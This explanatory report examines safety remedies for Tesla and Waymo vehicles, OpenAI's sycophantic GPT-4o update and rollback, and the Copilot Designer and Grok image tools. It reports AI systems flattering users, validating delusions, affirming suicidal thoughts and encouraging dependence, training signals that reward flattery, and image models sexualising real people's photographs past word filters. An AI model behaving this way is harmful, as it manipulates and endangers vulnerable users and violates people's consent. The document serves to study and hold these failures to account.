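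NHTSA already had reports of 20 crashes in cars with the new software. In nine, the car hit something in its path, in six it lost grip, and in five the driver had accidentally turned off the automated steering. The original investigation had included all three types of crash. NHTSA's opening notice recorded no injuries.

The agency also tested the cars itself. With the cabin camera covered, its engineers found no difference in when the warnings began under the old and new software. The result was preliminary and applied to only one condition, but it concerned the central defect, since the warnings were supposed to keep drivers attentive.

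Another difficulty was that the remedy kept changing. Tesla had already changed the sensitivity of the extra monitoring that ran once Autopilot was on. It had also released separate updates to reduce two kinds of crash that NHTSA had raised with it before the recall, and NHTSA asked why the recall did not include them. A regulator assessing software has to establish which version was running on which date.

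In its letter of 6 May 2024, NHTSA demanded the engineering evidence behind each part of the remedy, including any tests with human drivers and any estimate of the crashes it would prevent. It also asked how many cars had the new slowdown setting switched on. Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" Tesla had much analysis showing that the fixes would improve safety.

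The most useful request was for mileage. NHTSA asked Tesla how far its cars had driven on Autopilot each month before the recall, and each week afterwards with and without the remedy. Let $c_0$ and $m_0$ be the number of crashes and the miles driven on Autopilot before the update, and $c_1$ and $m_1$ the same figures for updated cars. The proportional reduction in the crash rate is then

$$1 - \frac{c_1/m_1}{c_0/m_0}$$

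Even this test would be fair only if both periods had similar roads, weather and crash severity. Six crashes on slippery roads, for example, could be partly due to the remedy's release in winter. For Tesla, the public documents give $c_1 = 20$ for the first few months but not the mileage, so the crash rate could have fallen sharply, stayed level or risen. The 20 crashes show that the remedy did not eliminate the problem. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result more than two years after opening the query.

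### Waymo's cars and stopped school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates taxis with nobody in the driver's seat, so it has no inattentive driver to warn and can fix a driving fault in the software itself. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing. Every US state requires vehicles to stop in that situation. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

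Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or folded away its stop sign. Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled cars and finished updating them on 17 November, before it filed the recall on 10 December.

In a letter of 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by Waymo cars since the school year began. In one, a car passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stay off the roads from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it could guarantee compliance. This restriction would have worked even if the new software did not. A district spokesman said Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation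 into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). He added that the company had received its 20th citation by 1 December, two weeks after the update.

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered that the update had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers in this important area". His statement, quoted in KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025), included no violation rate for Waymo or human drivers. Waymo also pointed out that nobody had been injured, and that its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates. Independent analyses support its claim to be safer overall, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

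Waymo's crash record is a strong argument against taking its cars off the road altogether. But it is little evidence of how safely they behave around school buses, because a car can illegally pass a stopped bus many times without hitting anyone. It would be more relevant to compare how often Waymo's cars and human drivers illegally pass the stopped buses they meet.

More violations followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the NTSB opened its own investigation. NHTSA began a separate inquiry that month after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car, so the collision did not involve the school-bus fault.

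On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into the school-bus remedy. It had found that most of the incidents reported in its first investigation took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo completed the update (NHTSA, *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). As of that month, NHTSA had not decided whether the remedy was adequate.

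### Violation rates before and after Waymo's update

According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars were driving two million miles a week in late 2025. At that pace, they drove about 26 million miles in the roughly 13 weeks between mid-August, when Austin's school year starts, and the update. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's recorded six. If all 25 happened in those weeks, there was about one known violation per million miles. The true rate was probably higher, because the mileage includes every city where Waymo operated, while the violations come from only two school districts.

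No comparable figure exists for the period after the update, but Austin's weekly counts allow a rough check of the first fortnight. Nineteen violations in 13 weeks is about 1.5 a week, so an unrepaired fleet would have had an average of 2.9 in two weeks. If violations occur independently at that rate, the chance of seeing no more than one is

$$e^{-2.9}(1 + 2.9) \approx 0.21$$

or about one in five. Even if the citation of 1 December was the only violation after the update, then, it was weak evidence of an improvement. Schools also close for Thanksgiving during those two weeks, which makes a low count still less surprising. There may have been more than one, since CBT News reported five violations in November without saying how many came after the 17th.

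NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the update doesn't prove that the update failed either. The later period lasted nearly a year, compared with about three months of term before the update. With three times as many weeks, there could be more incidents even at a lower weekly rate.

Waymo's own statement helps to estimate how much the update reduced the incidents. If every incident led to a citation and the last one came by the end of March, more than half of the incidents happened in the 19 weeks after the update, and fewer than half in the 13 weeks of term before it. The weekly number therefore fell by less than a third over those 19 weeks, and the real improvement was probably smaller, because that period included school holidays. The rate per mile could have fallen further if Waymo was driving more, and closer scrutiny may have caught violations that were previously missed.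 Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with Peña's confidence in December that the update had largely solved the problem.

They also suggest that Waymo's later changes may have worked better than the first update. But schools close for the summer, and a violation is cited only if it is recorded, often by a camera on the bus. Waymo's logs could provide the missing denominator, the number of stopped buses its cars have met. If the cars have passed none illegally since March, applying the rule of three to that number would give an upper limit on the violation rate.

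## GPT-4o's flattery: testers' doubts, a rollback and what remained

Chatbots can be more or less agreeable, and many users enjoy the flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Some of its testers had felt before the release that something was wrong, and users soon complained that the model praised them absurdly. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but according to later reporting, the version it restored was also sycophantic.

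### How approval turns into flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains each update first on examples of good answers, then with reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes its own answers, OpenAI scores them with several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

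People often approve of answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 people, participants rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

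*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning, which raises the reward while keeping the model close to its starting behaviour. If the model can give either a flattering or a candid answer, the odds after training are

$$\frac{P(\text{flattering})}{P(\text{candid})} = \frac{P_0(\text{flattering})}{P_0(\text{candid})}\; e^{(r_f - r_c)/\beta}$$

Here $P_0$ is the probability before training, $r_f$ and $r_c$ are the rewards for the two answers, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. Suppose the model flatters 20% of the time at first. If the main signal lowers the reward for flattery by $\beta$, the rate falls to about 8%. If user feedback then raises that reward by $2\beta$, the rate after training is about 40%. These numbers are invented, and real training only approximates the formula, but they show how a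 new signal can outweigh an old one still in place. OpenAI similarly believed that its changes had together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept sycophancy in check.

User approval is only part of the cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models after each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before any training on people's preferences, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. These were small models that had not learned from ChatGPT's feedback buttons, so the result doesn't contradict OpenAI's explanation of what changed in April. But it suggests that the model would still be sycophantic without the new signal.

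### What the checks before release measured

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it.

| Check | What it measured | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, on stored sets of prompts | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to reach trials with users |
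| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Some felt that it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users who received the new version | Users liked it |

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to model behavior, discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required for a launch specifically tracked it. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the launch process. Its competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

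The A/B test was a poor substitute because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had used in training. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in a test based on those ratings. The DC-10's warning light had a similar weakness, since it depended on the same linkage as the door handle it was supposed to check.

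How often users return is also an ambiguous measure, because a company that counts every return visit as a success would include visits from people who are doing badly. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused their problems, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more.

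### The release and the rollback

OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the company had improved GPT-4o's "intelligence and personality". Users posted examples of its flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI later acknowledged more serious effects, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

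By Sunday, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night, as an interim remedy, it changed the *system prompt*, the written instructions that the model receives with each conversation. OpenAI said this reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The flawed version had been in use for about five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

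Users liked the update in the A/B test but later complained about it. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) offers a possible explanation. The researchers had 1,500 people make decisions, some after talking to a chatbot that already tended to support their views. When the researchers made the chatbot even more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Users may therefore like flattery only up to a point. The public complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical.

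### Two accounts of the testers' doubts

In its review of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged as part of our internal hands-on testing". Some expert testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some had said that the model felt slightly off. Test results and feedback from trial users were favourable, and OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

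Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. They report that the candidate, known internally as HH, had won the A/B test. Four employees said users were more likely to return to it daily. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH "felt off" and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. Three employees said the team had created a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss the sycophancy.

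OpenAI's account is strong evidence that it considered the testers' doubts and released the update anyway, because the company had little reason to admit this if it were untrue. It doesn't show how many testers objected or who made the final decision. The Times account is better evidence of what worried staff, since several independently described discussions of sycophancy. It doesn't show that the people who approved the release had read the channel, or that the team formally asked them to stop the release. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the team "warned against the release", which goes further than the Times did.

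Both accounts could be literally true if staff discussed sycophancy on Slack but recorded only vaguer concerns in the test results. Either way, OpenAI overruled the testers' general doubts. Whether it also overruled a specific warning about sycophancy depends on what the decision-makers had been told. OpenAI already knew about the flaw, since it acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risks of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

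### The version that came back

OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March, and Altman soon posted that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, these included GG. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding over its predecessors.

In March, before HH existed, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had also received a wave of emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. At the time, the company was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

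The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Reporters gathered these cases individually, so the cases can't show how often such crises happen or whether the chatbot caused them. They suggest the danger extended beyond the five days of HH. GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and more likely to challenge delusions.

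### New rules for launches

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let some users try certain versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In training, it planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

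These rules address the decision OpenAI got wrong in April, but the company still makes the judgement itself, under commercial pressure. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement" and says people come back because ChatGPT is useful.

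### How many people showed signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gave the company's first estimates of how common such conversations were. In a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% showed unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

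ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure is equivalent to

$$0.0007 \times 800{,}000{,}000 = 560{,}000 \text{ people a week}$$

The 560,000 figure is an estimate based on possible signs of psychosis in users' text, so it doesn't measure how many people had psychosis, let alone how many ChatGPT made ill. OpenAI warned that its system had to accept some false alarms to find enough real cases. Because such cases are rare, even a low error rate matters. If the system wrongly flagged 35 in every 100,000 users, 280,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. It would also miss people who showed no recognisable signs. The total over several months could be higher than in any one week, because different people would have crises.

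The three percentages can't simply be added, since one person may fall into more than one group. The Decoder put the number affected at about three million a week, which is roughly what adding them gives. But mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking, though that range covers people who may be vulnerable rather than people in a crisis.

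### OpenAI's evidence that later models improved

OpenAI updated GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. It reported large reductions in responses that fell short of its standards.

| Kind of conversation | Fall in poor responses in live use | Fall compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians | Responses meeting OpenAI's standards in automated tests, before and after |
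|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

OpenAI built the automated tests around cases its existing models handled badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), so the old model was bound to score poorly. That helps explain why these results look the most impressive, with failures in the first row falling from 73% to 8%, a reduction of about 90%. The clinicians' ratings are more independent, though the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other two columns use the GPT-5 version of 15 August as their baseline.

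The live figures are the most relevant to the public, but OpenAI gave the size of the reduction without the underlying failure rate. A 65% reduction leaves about a third of the failures, which could be a few conversations a day or thousands. Growth in use probably did not cancel the gain. Even if all of ChatGPT's growth from 500 million to 800 million weekly users had come after August, total failures would still have fallen by about 44%, provided each person used it as before.

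Outside researchers agreed that GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two in October and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but weak at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI said it had improved this and reported over 95% reliability in its own tests of difficult long conversations. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), human raters described GPT-4o claiming to be conscious and strongly reinforcing delusions. One rater thought GPT-5 seemed to understand that it was a machine, but another saw it redirect a user and reinforce the user's delusion in the same sentence.

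*Lost in Delusion* (2026) found no significant difference in safety between the later GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 when simulated users were delusional, while the open models it tested did worse. Models still varied widely in the delusional conversations of *DelusionEval* (2026), endorsing a delusion at rates from about 12% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 62% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

### Sycophancy in current models

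Ordinary sycophancy has proved harder to reduce. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight widely used models in 390 conversations designed to provoke sycophancy. In each conversation, a simulated user sent five messages and adapted to the model's replies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of the conversations, the second-lowest rate after Grok 4.6's 26.2%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. The scenarios were chosen to be difficult and another AI model was the judge, so these rates don't show how often the models flatter people in everyday use.

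In 94% of the failures, the sycophancy appeared after the first reply. A developer who tests only single answers would miss most of it.

Newer models are not consistently less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found that average sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 in generation 2.0 to 1.83 in generation 2.5, then fell to 1.48 in generation 3.0.

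Whether this does much harm in ordinary use is disputed. The standard chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment gave people 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet people who consulted it made less polarised choices than people without a chatbot, apparently because it also gave them useful information. That is reassuring about decisions such as how to invest money, but the experiment did not cover what worries psychiatrists most, which is a vulnerable person talking to a chatbot for hours a day over several months.

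### Why GPT-4o stayed until 2026

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers after the protests. OpenAI thus kept a model with a known flaw available partly because people had become attached to the behaviour that made it risky.

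OpenAI (2026) said it brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed time to move work such as creative writing to another model, and because they preferred GPT-4o's warmth. These are reasonable grounds for a transition, since suddenly removing a chatbot that people rely on can also distress them. During the delay, OpenAI provided some protection by redirecting sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

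*FIGS* suggests why a replacement can seem cold. When Pulipaka and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures dropped from 27.4% to 3.1%, but it more often ignored or misrepresented users' feelings. Those failures rose from 0.9% to 15.5% in conversations designed to test for them. A third prompt, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, cut sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder. This suggests developers don't have to choose between flattery and indifference, although the researchers had tuned the prompt to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

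OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, adding warmer personalities and letting users adjust the tone. In January 2026 it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, more than nine months after the rollback. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, outside developers could still use it in their own products.

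### The lawsuits

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that GPT-4o helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related cases in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. One of the newer suits concerns Alice Carrier, who died in July 2025, about two months after the rollback. Her mother alleges that ChatGPT affirmed her suicidal thoughts and urged her to keep talking to it rather than to people around her. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

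Other plaintiffs describe delusions. In a suit filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that GPT-4o reinforced her former partner's paranoia and helped him harass her (The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*). She claims that OpenAI flagged his account as a threat, restored it after a human review and ignored three warnings. In October, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works alleged that months of manipulation by ChatGPT had caused their psychosis (IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026)).

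Florida became the first state to sue, on 1 June 2026. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to one week to release GPT-4o in May 2024, before a Google launch, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. These allegations are separate from the dispute over the April 2025 update. Florida also alleges that OpenAI used sycophancy to draw people into longer conversations, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical or mental health care and that it has kept improving its responses with experts' help.

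Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. The states also cite sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that "no system is perfect" and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users (Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*). Texas then filed a similar suit, and OpenAI told FOX 7 Austin that it wanted safety rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (*Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). California's suit in November concerned AI agents instead, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered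 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The states mainly have to prove that OpenAI misled consumers. The families have to link the chatbot's behaviour to a particular death, which is harder. OpenAI's 2025 admissions may help show that it knew about sycophancy, but not that sycophancy caused any one person's illness or suicide. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis without it.

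Not all the cases concern GPT-4o. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, allege that ChatGPT drew him from Stoic philosophy towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way between January and April 2026 (LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026)). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in mid-February, so most of that period came afterwards. If the family's account is right, newer models could still fail a vulnerable user over a long series of conversations.

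## Image generators: Microsoft's Copilot Designer and xAI's Grok

OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's flattery by replacing the model. When image generators from Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, produced violent or sexual pictures, the companies kept the tools running but limited what users could type, who could use the tools, or where. Reporters then tested both tools again and still got the kinds of pictures that had caused the complaints.

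### Shane Jones's warnings about Copilot Designer

Copilot Designer generated images from written prompts, using technology that Microsoft derived from OpenAI's DALL-E 3. Shane Jones, a software engineering lead who had worked at Microsoft for six and a half years, tested it for months and found that it readily produced violent and sexual images. "There were not very many limits on what that model was capable of," he told CNBC, as quoted by IT Brew (2024).

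He first reported the images inside Microsoft in December 2023, according to Windows Central. He told CNBC that Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, and that when OpenAI did not answer, he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He said Microsoft's lawyers then told him to delete the letter, which he did. Kowatek's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* also reports that he accused the legal team of blocking his attempts to warn the public. He took his concerns to US senators in January 2024, and on 6 March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

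In his letter to Khan, quoted by Fortune (2024), Jones wrote that one of the most serious risks was that the tool could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user". The prompt "car accident", for example, tended to produce pictures that included a sexualised woman. He also objected that Microsoft marketed the tool as safe for children, WHDH reported. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw it until it had better safeguards, or at least to warn customers.

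Microsoft replied that it appreciated Jones's efforts to make its technology safer and had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" to him. Jones said he had by then spent three months trying to get the company to act.

Accounts differ on whether Microsoft overruled Jones. The Decoder (2024) reported that the company had not responded to his requests to withdraw Copilot Designer, but Jones told Khan that it had "refused that recommendation". The product stayed available to the public in either case, though only a refusal would count as overruling him.

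### The words Microsoft blocked

Microsoft changed the tool within two days of the letters. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) lists "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis, among the newly blocked prompts. The tool also refused to depict children or teenagers as assassins with assault rifles and warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024) tried the blocked terms and confirmed they no longer worked. Microsoft told CNBC that it was "continuously monitoring, making adjustments, and putting additional controls in place", according to GZERO Media.

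These blocks were a poor match for the problem Jones had described. The tool itself had added the disturbing content in response to "pro choice", a phrase that does not request violence. Blocking the phrase stopped those pictures, but it also stopped people from making ordinary illustrations of a political subject. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* noted that Microsoft had also blocked the misspelling "pro choce", which suggests that such a list has to cover many variants.

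Copilot still produced violent pictures when CNBC typed "car accident", the example Jones had given the FTC, according to Kowatek's *Microsoft’s Copilot now blocks some prompts that generated violent and sexual images*. It could also still produce Disney characters and other copyrighted material.

### What filters and retraining leave possible

A word filter checks the prompt before the model runs. It is quick to add and easy to test, but it does not block other wordings of the same request, and it cannot block a harmful picture generated from a harmless prompt.

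An output classifier is a second program that examines the finished picture and blocks it if its estimate of harm passes a set threshold. It works however the user phrased the request, so it could have caught the violent car accidents. But it misses some harmful pictures and blocks some innocent ones, and a stricter threshold blocks more of both. The picture alone also may not show whether the person in it consented, because the same image of an adult in a bikini could be a holiday snap or an attempt to humiliate a colleague. To tell the difference, the developer also has to check the request and the photograph the user uploaded.

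Retraining changes the model itself so that it produces harmful images less often. A developer can also leave certain material out of the training data. These changes apply wherever the company uses the model, but retraining can fail on unfamiliar inputs and worsen harmless answers, as the repairs to language models described earlier did.

Suppose a model answers a share $m$ of some kind of request with a harmful picture. A word filter stops a share $f$ of those requests, and a classifier catches a share $c$ of the harmful pictures that remain. If the layers work independently, the share of requests that ends with a harmful picture reaching the user is

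$$h = m(1-f)(1-c)$$

With invented values of 80% for $m$, 50% for $f$ and 90% for $c$, the result is 4%. If the company offers the same model through another app and forgets to add the filters, users of that app get harmful pictures 80% of the time. If retraining cut $m$ to 8%, the rate would be 8% in the unfiltered app and 0.4% in the filtered one.

### Grok's edits of real people's photographs

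xAI launched the image generator Grok Imagine in 2025. In December it merged its editing tools into X, Musk's social network, where anyone with an account could ask the chatbot Grok to alter a photograph that somebody else had posted. Grok published the result as a public reply. Late that month, users began asking it in large numbers to put women into bikinis or sexual poses. The AI-detection company Copyleaks thought the trend might have started with adult performers promoting themselves, but users almost immediately turned it on women who had apparently not consented, according to Gold, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, a CNN report.

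AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined more than 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Of the images that showed people, 53% had someone in minimal clothing such as underwear or a bikini, and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had generated about three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

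Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". The estimate counted all sexualised images, not only naked ones, so his statement doesn't contradict it. He also said that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal, and that if "adversarial hacking" of prompts led to something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". The requests that reporters later described were in plain English and involved no hacking.

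Several news outlets quoted an apology from Grok. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) pointed out that a user had prompted the chatbot to write it and that xAI had issued no such statement. On 1 January, an xAI employee posted a reply saying the team was looking into tightening the guardrails, which is a better sign of what the company knew.

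### Warnings inside X and xAI

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a *Washington Post* investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, drew on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, some of them unnamed. Two people said X's safety teams had earlier warned management repeatedly that the AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The teams also had trouble finding out whom to contact at xAI. For most of 2025, xAI's own safety team, which was responsible for preventing major harms, had two or three members.

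A source told Gold that staff had taken their concerns about inappropriate content to Musk as well. Another source said Musk had long disliked "over-censoring", and that at a meeting shortly before the scandal he "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Grok Imagine. Around that time, three senior employees who worked on safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving.

If these sources are right, some warnings probably got lost between two companies and others reached Musk, who wanted fewer restrictions. That comes close to overruling them, but no source describes him rejecting a particular proposal. xAI answered CNN with an automated message, "Legacy Media Lies", and neither Musk nor xAI responded to the *Post*'s detailed questions.

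The *Post* also reports that xAI at first told staff to skip sexual material when they labelled data, so that Grok would not learn to make it. Two people said this rule had changed by the summer of 2025, and one who worked on the image generator had permission to label AI-made nudes. This person often saw requests to "undress" someone and estimated that Grok fulfilled about 90% of them. The figure is one employee's impression. If the account of the rule change is accurate, xAI dropped a control on what the model learned months before it had to add restrictions around the model.

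### Successive restrictions and the tests that followed

xAI and X first went after users. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, and X said it was removing such material and suspending accounts. This works only after the picture exists. X's usual method of finding child abuse images, which compares uploads with a database of known ones, was also little help, because a newly generated picture is not in the database.

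On 9 January, Grok began telling X users that they needed a paid subscription to generate or edit images. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still let people make pictures without paying. Henry Ajder, a deepfakes expert, told Fortune (2026) that "a month's subscription is not a robust solution". A paywall may discourage casual users and makes the rest easier to trace, but subscribers' requests go to the same model.

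X announced a narrower restriction on 14 January, saying it had put in place "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). It said it would also block users from creating such images where they are illegal, and that xAI would do the same in the Grok app. The *Post* found that people in the United States could still make such images in the app afterwards.

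Reuters ran the most systematic test, which is reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another. They asked Grok for sexually provocative or humiliating versions and told it that the people pictured had not consented.

| Reuters test | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
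| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful attempts in the first round, the reporters had also said that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade that person. Grok's public account on X, by contrast, was no longer producing these images in large numbers. The restriction had worked where the pictures spread fastest and were easiest for outsiders to see, but people could still make them in private.

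The fall from 82% to 67% is weak evidence of further improvement. If nothing had changed and every prompt were an independent trial, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Some prompts were follow-ups in the same conversation, so the uncertainty is greater than that figure suggests. xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

Grok produced no sexualised picture of the person in 24 of the 98 attempts, but not all of these failures showed that a safeguard had worked. Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In the other 17, it gave no reply, returned a generic error or produced pictures of different people.

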